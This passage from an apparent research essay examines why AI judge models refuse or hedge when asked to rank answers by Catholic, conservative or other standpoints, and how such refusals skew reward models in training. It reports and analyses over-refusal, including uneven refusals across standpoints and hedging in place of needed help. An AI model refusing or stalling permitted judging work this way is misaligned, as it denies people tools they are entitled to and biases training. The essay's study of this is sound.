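Other evidence fits the harm explanation less well. In the labeling experiments by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, models refused more often when asked to judge as a Muslim than as a Christian, but they gave Muslims slightly more latitude than Christians in telling jokes. Harm could account for both results, since speaking for a minority risks stereotyping it and mocking a minority is also harmful, but an explanation this flexible is hard to prove wrong. The link with harm also gives little reason to expect models to refuse conservative standpoints in general, and the models that Bućan and colleagues steered readily took on authoritarian personas.

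### Rules against taking sides

Developers also train models to stay neutral. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for replies that fit a set of character traits, some of which it has published. One begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Another is for Claude to try to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A third is for Claude to explain perspectives on subjects such as abortion rights and immigration without giving an opinion.

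A model with these traits might interpret "Which answer is better by Catholic teaching?" as a request to endorse Catholic teaching. This interpretation would make it cautious about progressive standpoints too. It should also be less cautious if the prompt asks which answer a Catholic theologian would prefer, because reporting someone's view is not endorsing it.

The companies' written rules would nevertheless permit a model to judge from a Catholic standpoint. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, generally has a model give context without taking a stance when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, but plainly condemn slavery and genocide. Users and developers can override the neutral default, with tighter limits in ChatGPT itself, and the model should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked. OpenAI also lists refusing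 to engage with controversial topics as one way a model could steer people. The company revised the document in August 2026, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the rules on political or moral views.

Anthropic similarly wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms that each side would recognize. It applies its standards of even-handedness on its own platforms, but customers who use Claude through the API, as a developer running a judge normally would, can configure it to reflect their own values within the usage policy. They can leave out Anthropic's standing instructions on neutrality, but the model keeps the traits it learned in training.

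OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that users and developers can change a model's tone by implication, but can override its objectivity only with explicit instructions. A prompt such as "You review answers for a Catholic diocese" implies a standpoint without telling the model to apply it. A model could follow these rules correctly and still return a neutral verdict when the developer wanted a Catholic one, so developers should state the standard explicitly.

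The Model Spec also includes examples in which an acceptable answer has a hedge. The model should comply when asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, but the approved answer opens by noting that his regime caused millions of deaths. The answer arguing that cities should limit buildings to three stories has no such caveat. Few people would object to the Stalin caveat in a conversation. But a model that generalizes from such examples could reasonably add caveats to whichever standpoints it considers objectionable, and it would then hedge unevenly without breaking any rule.

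Claude's behavior partly fits this explanation. Opus 4.8 rarely took a position on abortion but readily labeled other models' replies, a task that required no endorsement. Haiku 5.5 refused more often when users declared any political leaning, but a neutral rule can't explain why the increase was so much larger for conservatives. Anthropic trained Claude to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", so if the traits caused that difference, Anthropic didn't intend it.

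Unintended effects are plausible, because training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers write down. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations, and that training can't cover every case. Ranking answers by Catholic doctrine is probably rare in training data for a chat assistant.

A model's stated reasons are not enough to establish why it treats standpoints differently. Li and colleagues found that 70 percent of refusals of harmful requests cited ethics or harm, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the provider's policy and 1 percent cited inability. The shares could be very different for religious or political judgments. Anthropic also writes the traits it wants a model to learn in the first person, so a model that has learned one may present a company rule as its own moral principle.

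### Adjusting to the user

A model may also treat standpoints differently because it adapts its answers to suit whoever is asking. If so, its verdicts under the same instruction should vary with the person asking, much as GPT-3.5's refusals depended on whether a request matched the user's politics.

The jokes provide some further support. Models were much more permissive when people joked about their own group. Claude refused a Muslim's jokes about Muslims 36 percentage points less often than jokes about Muslims with no named speaker, and a Christian's jokes about Christians 29 points less often. A model acting as a judge might be similarly permissive when a Catholic organization asks for a Catholic verdict on advice to Catholics. However, some requests began "I am a..." and others asked for a joke "from" a person who could be a fictional character. Kim and colleagues combined the two, so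 the difference may partly reflect how the model treats the joke rather than how it treats the user.

On abortion, Opus 4.8 answered strong conservatives most often but did not simply agree with them, so a tendency to please users doesn't explain the pattern very well. Such a tendency also seems more likely to soften verdicts than to cause refusals, because a refusal pleases hardly anyone.

This explanation may matter less in a training run. The judge there usually receives thousands of prompts with the same wording and no description of a user, so nothing indicates that one request comes from a Catholic and the next from an atheist. The judge might infer the user's views from the standpoint it is asked to apply, but then sycophancy would make it apply that standpoint more readily.

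### Not knowing the standpoint well enough

A non-answer can also hide a lack of skill. A judge that knows Catholic teaching only vaguely might discuss both answers at length because it can't tell which the Church would favor. If this is the main problem, the judge should do badly on obscure standpoints even when they are uncontroversial, and a written summary of the doctrine should help a great deal. A one-page guide did greatly improve Gemini's Catholic advice in FaithfulBench, although giving advice is a different task. The models that Debevc and colleagues tested were poor at playing the authoritarian left but hardly ever refused, which looks more like a lack of skill than an objection.

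Lack of skill is a poor explanation for refusals on familiar subjects. Haiku refused far more often on abortion than on Ukraine, though it can presumably describe the main positions on abortion at least as well.

A model given a written standard for judging may not read it as intended. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

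OpenAI had told the judge model only to apply the document, but warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. A rule that a model should "generally" help present any opinion leaves a lot to interpret. The 20 percent disagreement may include people who understood the rules but disliked them, so it is not an error rate. To measure errors, OpenAI would have needed rankings from people who knew what the rules were intended to mean, and it noted that such people could not review hundreds of thousands of rankings. A developer using a model to judge by Catholic teaching has the same problem, since ordinary Catholics may disagree with the Catechism and theologians have limited time.

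### Filters outside the model

Sometimes a filter outside the model prevents a verdict. OpenAI points out that the system users reach also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter that reacts to words in the two answers should block the same pairs whichever standpoint the developer assigns, but one that reacts to the instruction could block one standpoint more than another. In both cases, a developer who runs an open-weight model on its own computers without the filter should get the missing verdicts.

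Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because many of the models that wrote refusals in the labeling experiments were open-weight. Filters are still worth checking for, since a blocked request and a model's refusal look identical in a log that records only missing verdicts.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a developer could introduce political restrictions. They could be trained into the model, through the selection of training text or later training on examples or preferences, or added through restrictive instructions and external guards. In the paper's main illustration, Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight Chinese model, refused a question sensitive in China but answered one sensitive in France.

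Yadav and colleagues tried to separate political censorship from safety refusals. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, then replaced each with a bland question that began "Can you answer questions about" and listed the prompt's topics. They treated a refusal of the bland version as censorship, since the harmful wording was gone. If a model refused 20 percent of the original prompts and 5 percent of the bland ones, three quarters of its refusals would have depended on the original wording. The remaining quarter might not be censorship, because a model that has learned to associate a topic with harm would also refuse the bland question, even if nobody intended to censor anything.

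### What happens inside the model

Studying a model's internal activity is one way to distinguish inability from unwillingness. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over prompts that call for refusal, then subtract the average for harmless prompts. The difference is a direction associated with refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed such directions for 11 sets of prompts in small open-weight models. Some prompts were harmful, some asked for things the model couldn't do or assumed that it had a body, and others were too vague to answer. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and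 the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for replies about inability or missing information.

A judge that declines because an AI has no religion might therefore differ internally from one that declines because it considers the ranking harmful. Researchers could check which kind of refusal a judge's non-answers resemble under a Catholic instruction and under a secular one. The result is unlikely to be perfectly clean, because Joad and colleagues also found that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features. Strengthening any of the directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the main difference was in how it refused. The prompt sets also covered different subjects, which may account for some of the distance between the directions.

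Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that two small models represent persona and refusal largely separately, and that persona affects whether a refusal the model has already computed appears in its reply. If assigned standpoints work similarly, a judge could assess the same material the same way under two standpoints but refuse under only one. This might help explain why adding a persona reduced refusals in the gpt-oss simulations but appeared to increase them in some labeling models. The evidence is indirect, because Zhong and Li tested a compliant personality on harmful requests, not a value system.

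### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the behavior described so far has more than one possible explanation. Haiku's refusals on abortion could come from a rule about neutrality or from a learned association between the topic and harm. Its extra refusals for conservatives could reflect learned associations with the word "conservative" or what the model infers about the user. A long reply with no verdict could mean that a judge is avoiding endorsement or that it doesn't know the doctrine.

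Comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training would help test these explanations, because they differ on when a gap between standpoints should appear. Small changes to the prompt would provide a second test.

| Explanation | When the gap should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between groups and harm | After training on harmful requests | Choosing questions that involve no protected group |
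| Rules against taking sides | After training for neutrality | Asking what a Catholic would conclude |
| Adjusting to the user | After training on human preferences | Removing or changing the description of the user |
| Lack of skill | Before any training as an assistant | Supplying the relevant doctrine |
| Outside filters | At no stage, if the model runs without them | Running the model locally |

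Comparing the base model with the finished one is the easiest comparison to run, and would show whether a gap existed before the model was trained as an assistant. Occhipinti and colleagues found that group profiles helped base models but not tuned ones on average, which suggests that tuning causes some of the problem. But this comparison can't show which part of the tuning is responsible.

Researchers need a model's intermediate versions to see what each stage of training changes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* compared one such pair from Tulu-3, and silent departures from the task rose sharply after preference training. But Liu and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback were easier to steer toward an assigned view than those trained only on examples. The two studies used different tasks, so preference training might make a model better at voicing a view but less reliable at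 following instructions on sensitive material, and a value-conditioned judge has to do both.

Even comparing successive versions of a model may not reveal the cause, because developers often mix safety examples, ordinary instructions and neutrality examples in the same training stage. A stronger test would train several copies of one version, leaving out a different kind of example each time. If the gap between Catholic and secular instructions disappeared only when the neutrality examples were missing, those examples would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to measure more than written refusals, since a base model may never produce one. They could record the probability each version assigns to answers A and B, and compare the more probable answer with verdicts from people who know the standpoint.

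## When is a refusal to judge from a standpoint justified?

A model has good reason to refuse when its verdict would train another model to give dangerous or false advice, or to treat some people as inferior. It has much less reason to refuse because a standpoint is unpopular or contested. Three arguments against refusing are each partly right: applying a standard is not endorsing it, people who hold a standpoint are entitled to tools that represent it, and a refusal leaves the model's default values in place. But none of them accounts for the effect of a verdict in a training run, which makes another model more likely to act on the standpoint.

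### Applying a standard without endorsing it

People often state what a set of rules requires without accepting the rules. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called these detached statements. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses one of Raz's examples, in which an Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it what he should do. When the friend answers, both understand that he is reporting what Jewish law requires and not what he himself thinks the man ought to do. A language model that picks one answer over another by Catholic teaching is in much the same position as the friend.

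McBride compares two ways of spelling out the friend's advice:

- Narrow: if you intend to follow Jewish law, you ought to do this.
- Wide: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to follow Jewish law, you do this.

On the narrow reading, a person's intention is enough to create a real obligation. McBride rejects this and defends the wide reading, which a person can satisfy by either doing the act or giving up the intention. He tests it on an extreme case: "You ought: If you intend to be a serial killer, to murder several people." On the wide reading, this does not recommend murder. A separate norm against killing outweighs it, so the person ought to give up the intention.

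A verdict can be correct by a standard that nobody should follow. Refusing to rank answers from a Catholic standpoint because an AI has no religion, or because the ranking would endorse Catholicism, is a mistake, since applying a standard doesn't require holding or endorsing it. But a refusal could be consistent with this distinction if the reason for it is that nobody should act on the standard.

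American lawyers work under a similar principle. Under Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation*, representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's political, social or moral views. Wendel (2022) argues in *Lawyer Shaming* that lawyers are still accountable for the clients they represent. He thinks they have a complete defense in many cases, but that the social value of legality does not justify every representation.

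The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 6.2 Accepting Appointments* lets a lawyer seek to avoid a court appointment if the client or cause is so repugnant that the lawyer would probably represent the client badly. This suggests that a model has a practical reason to refuse when it can't apply a standpoint faithfully. A missing verdict is better than a distorted one because the developer can see that it is missing. The comparison is limited, though, because a lawyer faces an opposing lawyer and a court that decides the case, while a model judging in a training run often faces neither.

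### Who is entitled to a judge that represents them?

A diocese that builds an assistant for its own members has a strong claim to a judge that applies Catholic teaching. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that such claims have limits, no matter how many people share the values. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to raise a child properly. A parenting assistant trained to share that view would affect children who did not choose it.

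Kazeev and Phan propose a floor for all models, which is to aim for competence within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, a model should adapt to local conventions, such as date formats, and to real trade-offs, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. A value counts as a trade-off if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and a model can adopt either side without breaching the floor. Refusal is a fallback for requests that no answer could satisfy within the constraints.

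Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that this floor is itself a product of Western culture. They grant that any defense of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each component can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality, and competence against outcomes. This reply works well for a question about the age of the Earth but less well for equality. "People of my race matter more" is not a factual claim, and a model could act on it honestly and lawfully under a government that consistently enforced segregation. Kazeev and Phan want the floor to rule out caste segregation, but it seems to need a further principle of equal standing to do so. That principle is easy to defend, but it is a moral commitment, not an external benchmark.

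### Why a refusal is not neutral

A broader argument supports the third claim, that refusing leaves the default values in force. In *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can't avoid taking positions. In their view, the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, neutrality favors values such as tolerance, and doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Training adds technical obstacles, since models learn from slanted data and from raters with their own views.

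Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth approximating, and they suggest eight ways to do it. The first four apply to a single response, the next three to a whole system, and the last to the full range of available systems.

| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to respond | Withholds information people may need |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts but no answer | Can confuse users or hint at a view |
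| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Can make weak views look credible |
| Output transparency | Labeling a biased response as biased | The response can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating users and comparable topics alike | Ignores relevant differences between users |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's outlook | Can reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | Disclosing a system's overall leanings | Users may be swayed anyway |
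| Neutrality through diversity | Offering systems with different leanings | Some of the systems may be unsafe |

Value-conditioned judges are most useful for reflective neutrality and for neutrality through diversity, because both require assistants with different outlooks. If judges refuse to judge from only some standpoints, people who hold those standpoints lose both options. Fisher and colleagues also warn that one-sided refusals can bias a system as a whole, even though each refusal looks neutral.

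However, a refusal leaves the default values in force only if nothing better fills the gap, and a developer could send the missing pairs to human raters or another judge. Refusing under every standpoint alike would not help, because the model would then learn from whatever signal remained, which could carry the secular leanings that earlier tests found in judges with no assigned values.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a definition of neutrality that developers can test. They start with the responses that can't gain approval on one side without losing some on the other. The most neutral of these is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed policy issues, and averaged approval on a scale from 0 to 1:

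| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side approved of the two-paragraph answer only slightly less than an answer that gave only its own case, although on abortion conservative approval fell by 26 percent. Grok's default answer was just as even, but both sides liked it less. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal could also show no slant and fail to win approval.

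Their definition suits a general assistant better than a model asked to judge from a particular set of values. A Catholic who asks for Catholic guidance isn't asking for an answer that secular readers would like equally well. The definition also measures approval rather than truth or justice, and they chose only disputes about values, so it doesn't directly help with a doctrine that rests on false claims.

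### When the verdict trains another model

Raz's Catholic expert can speak freely because his listener knows that he is describing someone else's rules. A preference label records only that answer A beat answer B, not whose standpoint the judge used. A model trained on that label may learn to give answers like A to everyone, so the judge can promote a standpoint without endorsing it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges can shift another model's behavior just by choosing between pairs of answers.

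How much training on a judge's verdicts promotes the judge's standpoint depends on the training prompts. Suppose every prompt in the cohabitation example states that the couple wants Catholic guidance. The assistant can then learn to recommend waiting when someone asks for such guidance. If the prompts leave this out, it may learn to recommend waiting to every couple. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) provides some evidence that stating the context in the prompt can work. Models trained to show a trait under an instruction that asks for it may later show it mainly when the context calls for it. However, some of the trait still appeared in the models' ordinary behavior. The experiments also covered only training on example answers, whereas developers usually apply a judge's verdicts through reinforcement learning.

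The objection also applies to judges with no assigned standpoint, because their verdicts promote their default values. It is a reason to control how any judge's verdicts spread. It favors refusing the Catholic instruction alone if the default values are better than the Catholic ones. Anyone who refuses for that reason should say so, because the refusal is then a moral judgment rather than a way of staying neutral.

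The model usually can't tell whether its verdicts will train a diocesan assistant, train a general one or go into a research paper. A developer can state the purpose in the prompt, but the model can't check it. Most of the responsibility for how far the verdicts' influence spreads therefore rests with the developer, whose choice of training prompts matters more than anything the model can do when judging individual pairs of responses.

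### Religious language in abuse and crisis

Some verdicts could put people in danger. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tests how 14 models answer Christians who ask about doctrine or personal troubles. In one example, a woman's husband uses their church's teaching on submission to keep her in a situation where she feels unsafe, and she asks what the Bible says. A judge told only to reward respect for that teaching might prefer an answer that sends her back to him.

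Three language models scored the answers, partly on whether they recommended pastoral, clinical, legal or emergency help when it was needed. With no added guidance, the models failed to do this in 25 of 2,198 answers. The failure rate where help was needed must have been higher, because many of the questions, such as those about the Trinity, involved no danger. Average scores for recommending help, out of 100, varied with the instructions:

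| Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9 |
| General guidance, including when to refer people for help | 96.7 |
| The same, plus the user's tradition or preferences | 95.0 |
| The same, plus a request to compare perspectives | 92.8 |

Adding a religious tradition to the guidance reduced safety only a little. Asking for a comparison of perspectives reduced it somewhat more, and Chao suggests that deliberation can replace direct help when a situation is urgent. A woman in danger, for example, gains little from a survey of how different churches understand submission, so hedging is not always a safe compromise between answering and refusing.

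These scores come from language models, and Chao had not yet compared them with the judgments of clergy or theologians. In a preliminary check, GPT-5.4 played reviewers from five Christian traditions. The original judges gave higher scores than these simulated reviewers in 92 percent of comparisons, and their scores were about 9 points higher on average across all comparisons. The simulated reviewers agreed closely with one another about when an answer should recommend help, but this is weak confirmation because the same model played all five.

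Chao's scoring rules also address danger without requiring refusal. An answer that misses a risk of self-harm can receive at most 49 points out of 100, a failing score, however good its theology. A Catholic judge could use the same kind of limit, which would often be more faithful to Catholic teaching than refusing, since canon law allows a spouse to leave when the other causes grave danger. Refusal makes sense when both answers are dangerous and the developer's format forces the judge to pick a winner, because any verdict would then reward a dangerous answer.

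### Sexual ethics, racial supremacy and the age of the Earth

A model has little reason to refuse to judge from the standpoint of traditional sexual ethics. No measurement can settle whether a couple should wait until marriage, and advising them to wait puts nobody in danger. If the verdicts are used to train an assistant for people who want Catholic guidance, a refusal denies them a tool that secular users already have. Using the verdicts to train an assistant for everyone would be harder to justify, but so would using only a secular progressive judge's verdicts.

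Same-sex relationships are a harder subject. Some people see the Church's teaching on them as a rule about conduct, while others see it as a denial of gay people's equal standing. Whether a refusal is justified depends partly on who is right. A judge can still separate the moral teaching from claims that evidence can test. Under any standpoint, it can mark down an answer for inaccuracy if the answer calls same-sex attraction a disease or invents statistics about divorce after cohabitation.

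A doctrine of racial supremacy denies other people's standing by its own terms. Training an assistant to prefer answers that follow it would promote contempt for people who never agreed to be harmed, so a judge should refuse to help. But the purpose of the request matters. A historian might ask which of two pamphlets follows Nazi racial doctrine more closely, or a moderator might need examples ranked to train a filter. Those verdicts describe the doctrine without rewarding anyone for following it.

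Models in 2024 were poor at making such distinctions. They refused more often as a fascist than under any other ideology, which Luz de Araujo and Roth thought might be desirable, but they still answered about nine times in ten. They refused 9.02 percent of the time as a "black person", nearly as often as they did as a fascist and twice as often as they did as a "white person". On questions about social attitudes, GPT-4 refused 98 percent of the time as the far-right Austrian politician Jörg Haider and 23 percent as the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg. Its stated reason, that it could not answer as a real person, applied equally to both. A higher refusal rate for harmful standpoints can be right even when many individual refusals are arbitrary.

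Balance can also be a mistake on such subjects. Fisher and colleagues asked older models for opinions on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers considered direct answers appropriate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question another 17 percent. A judge that treated equal rights and racial supremacy as two reasonable perspectives would mislead people about both.

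The creationist case involves a factual question. Suppose a user asks how old the Earth is. Answer A says about 4.5 billion years and answer B says about 6,000. A judge told to apply young-earth creationism should pick B if asked which answer fits that belief. But using that verdict as a training label for the user's question would teach a model something false. The developer can avoid this by changing the question to "What do young-earth creationists believe about the age of the Earth?", for which B would be correct.

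A creationist standpoint also includes values that a judge can apply without giving up accuracy. If two answers both say the Earth is 4.5 billion years old but one mocks religious readers, a creationist judge could fairly prefer the other. Giving that age and the creationist one equal weight would be a mistake even for a judge aiming at neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had language models rate encyclopedia articles using a definition of neutrality that called for proportionate coverage and warned against exaggerating fringe views. Removing the definition from the prompt left 86 percent of the ratings in a sample unchanged, so the models apparently already applied much the same standard.

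### What equal refusal rates can show

A judge can refuse equally often under two standpoints even if more of its refusals are unjustified under one of them. Suppose a judge is asked to rate 1,000 pairs under each standpoint and refuses 50 each time, a rate of 5 percent. Under the first standpoint, reviewers find 40 pairs for which any verdict would reward dangerous advice, and the judge refused all 40 along with 10 others. Under the second, they find no such pairs. Of the pairs it should have judged, the judge therefore refused 10 of 960 (about 1 percent) under the first standpoint and 50 of 1,000 (5 percent) under the second.

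Refusal rates can fairly differ between two standpoints even when the judge sees identical pairs, because judging a pair can be harmless from one standpoint and dangerous from the other, depending on which answer each favors. The reviewers should include people from both standpoints and should agree on what counts as dangerous before they see which pairs the judge refused. Any remaining disagreements are worth publishing with the rates.

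Making refusal rates equal can also leave both groups worse off. A judge that refuses 2 percent of the time under a Catholic instruction and 4 percent under a secular one serves both groups better than one that refuses 30 percent of the time under each.

How much a gap matters depends on which of the above positions one accepts. For someone who values uniform neutrality, any gap between comparable standpoints needs an explanation. Kazeev and Phan would expect a gap wherever one standpoint falls below their floor and the other doesn't. The two views should agree about the couple who asked whether to live together. Neither a Catholic nor a secular verdict endangers anyone or depends on a false claim, so it would be hard to defend a judge that often refused to give one and readily gave the other.

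## How does a refused or softened verdict change the reward?

The effect of a refusal on training depends on how the developer's software handles the missing verdict. Recording a tie pulls the rewards of the two answers together, and asking a judge with no assigned standpoint to decide can reverse the preference. Dropping the comparison does no harm beyond the lost data if refusals are unrelated to which answer would have won, but that is doubtful when a judge refuses because of the subject. A softened verdict can be harmless or can remove much of a standpoint's influence, depending on whether the developer uses the letter the judge chose, its probabilities or its scores.

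The results below follow from the Bradley-Terry rule and an invented example. The example's refusal rates are illustrative, since few measured rates come from judges in a training run.

### From verdicts to a reward gap

Suppose the Catholic judge compares many pairs of answers to the couple's question about living together. In each pair, A advises them to wait and B advises them to move in. A faithful judge would prefer A in 80 percent of these comparisons and B in the rest, where A is curt or gets a fact wrong, for example.

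To keep the mathematics simple, let the reward model give every A answer one reward and every B answer another, so that only the gap d = r(A) − r(B) matters. If A wins a share p of the labels, the average log-likelihood per comparison is

L(d) = p × ln σ(d) + (1 − p) × ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is p − σ(d), so the likelihood peaks where σ(d) = p. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

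When A wins p = 80 percent of the labels, the reward gap is d = ln 4 = 1.386. The reward model reproduces this share, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences. The gap would be the same if the judge instead gave A a probability of 0.8 in every comparison.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows more generally that the fitted reward matches the true one if the comparison data follow the true distribution of preferences. Refusals can shift the data away from that distribution while the data set still looks normal.

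### Refusals recorded as ties

A developer who records a refusal as a tie gives each answer half a win. If the judge refuses a share q of the comparisons, whichever answer would have won, A's share becomes

p = 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q

With 5 percent refusals, A's share is 78.5 percent and the gap is 1.295, slightly smaller than it should be. With 30 percent refusals, the share falls to 71 percent and the gap to 0.895, about a third less than it should be.

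The loss matters more when standpoints compete. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of comparisons from a secular progressive judge that prefers B in 80 percent of cases. With no refusals, the two judges' preferences cancel out and the gap is zero. If the Catholic judge refuses 30 percent of the time and the secular judge 5 percent, A wins 71 percent of the Catholic judge's comparisons and 21.5 percent of the secular judge's. The average is 46.25 percent, which produces a gap of 0.15 in B's favor. This gap comes entirely from the difference in refusals, since every verdict the judges gave was faithful.

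Statisticians have studied genuine ties for decades. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, start from a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry rule in which raters tend to call a tie when two answers have similar rewards:

P(A wins) = e^d ÷ (e^d + θ)

P(B wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + θ × e^d)

Any remaining probability goes to a tie. The number θ sets how readily raters call a tie, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary rule. With a true gap of 1.386 and θ = 2, A wins 67 percent of comparisons, B wins 11 percent and 22 percent are ties. If raters must break those ties at random, A ends up with 78 percent, and an ordinary reward model learns a gap of 1.253. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that this shrinkage always occurs when one answer is better. They recommend recording ties and fitting the extended rule. Their models trained this way outperformed those trained with the ordinary rule, but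 language models had labeled the ties, and the researchers had no human data to test on.

Their remedy only partly suits refusals. The extended rule takes a tie as evidence that two answers are close, and a refusal on a moral question may be nothing of the kind. In the example with 30 percent refusals, A wins 56 percent of comparisons, B wins 14 percent and the rest look like ties. Fitting the extended rule to these shares gives

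d = ½ × [ln(0.56 ÷ 0.44) − ln(0.14 ÷ 0.86)] = 1.03

That is better than 0.895 but still well short of 1.386.

Some ties from a value-conditioned judge will be genuine verdicts. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish ties between equivalent answers, ties on close calls where people also hesitate, and ties despite a difference people can see. They built 100 pairs of correct answers in which one answer displayed citations but left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the fuller answer in 91 pairs. Telling the judges to ignore citations stopped them from choosing the worse answer because of its citations, but stricter instructions also led them to declare ties in some pairs where people had confirmed a preference.

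The judges remained at least 93 percent accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test on easy cases would not have revealed the problem. An instruction to "be fair to all views" could have a similar effect on a Catholic judge. A developer could check for this by including pairs in which Catholic reviewers consider one answer clearly, but not vastly, better than the other.

### Dropped comparisons

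Dropping refused comparisons is safe only when the refusals are random. If the judge refuses 30 percent of 1,000 comparisons at random, 700 remain, A still wins 80 percent of them, and the expected gap is still 1.386. The estimate is a little noisier, with its standard error, 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)), rising from 0.079 to 0.094.

But the judge may refuse more often when the faithful verdict is A, for instance because choosing A looks like endorsing a doctrine. Let a be the share of A verdicts that it withholds and b the share of B verdicts. Then

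d = ln 4 + ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

If the judge withholds half of its verdicts for A and none for B, 100 comparisons leave 40 verdicts for A and 20 for B, and the gap is 0.693. If it withholds three quarters, 20 remain on each side and the preference disappears. Withholding only 5 percent of the A verdicts would lower the gap to 1.335, so the damage would be slight at the refusal rates of most recent models. None of these cases can be detected from the surviving labels, because a two-to-one majority for A, for example, looks like an ordinary mild preference.

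*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) discusses this problem for tests that compare judges with human raters. Excluding a judge's abstentions measures its performance on the cases it decided. This equals its performance on all cases only under strong assumptions, typically that the chance of a missing verdict depends on features the researcher has recorded, such as the topic, and not on what the verdict would have been. Counting abstentions as negative verdicts or keeping them as a third category measures something different. In 24 recent papers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that researchers handled abstentions in different ways and rarely said why.

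Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found that judge models refused at different rates on identical prompts. When asked which of two passages better answered a query about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the time, Opus 4.7 about 5 percent and Haiku 4.5 never. Another 17 percent of Sonnet's replies were unreadable. Software that counted both as formatting failures would have reported a 42 percent failure rate and no refusals. They conclude that the missing verdicts are not missing at random. However, the subject was medicine, not a value system, and they don't show that Sonnet withheld verdicts for one kind of passage more than another.

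Dropping refused verdicts instead of counting them as failures can change which system looks best. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about drugs in several modes. Judges returned unreadable verdicts for 47 to 50 percent of the answers in its "graph" mode, compared with 30 to 35 percent in its "linear" mode. Graph mode came first when the researchers dropped unreadable verdicts, but linear mode came first when they counted them as failures. Refusals would affect the scores in the same way, although an unreadable verdict is not a refusal.

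Dropping refused comparisons also changes the mix of subjects in the reward model's training data. Suppose 50 of 100 comparisons concern contested moral questions, and the judge refuses 30 of those and none of the others. Then 20 of the remaining 70 comparisons concern these questions, so their share falls from 50 to 29 percent.

Refusing more often on some subjects than on others can distort the reward, even if the refusals are random within each subject. Suppose a Catholic judge refuses 30 of 50 moral comparisons and none of 50 others, and the reward model learns a single weight for giving religious reasons. The judge prefers answers with such reasons in 80 percent of the moral comparisons and 50 percent of the others. On the full data these answers win 65 percent of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.619. After the refusals they win 41 of 70 comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.346.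 A large reward model can learn separate weights for separate subjects, which would reduce the distortion, but it would have only 20 moral comparisons to learn from. Counting each of those 20 comparisons 2.5 times would restore the balance between subjects but would not replace the lost information.

Dropping refusals also shifts weight between standpoints. If the developer drops them from the mixture of Catholic and secular labels, each judge's labels keep their 80–20 split, but the secular judge supplies 95 labels for every 70 from the Catholic one. B's lead is then 0.18, slightly more than with ties. The developer should give each standpoint its intended weight before combining the data.

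### Refusals passed to another judge

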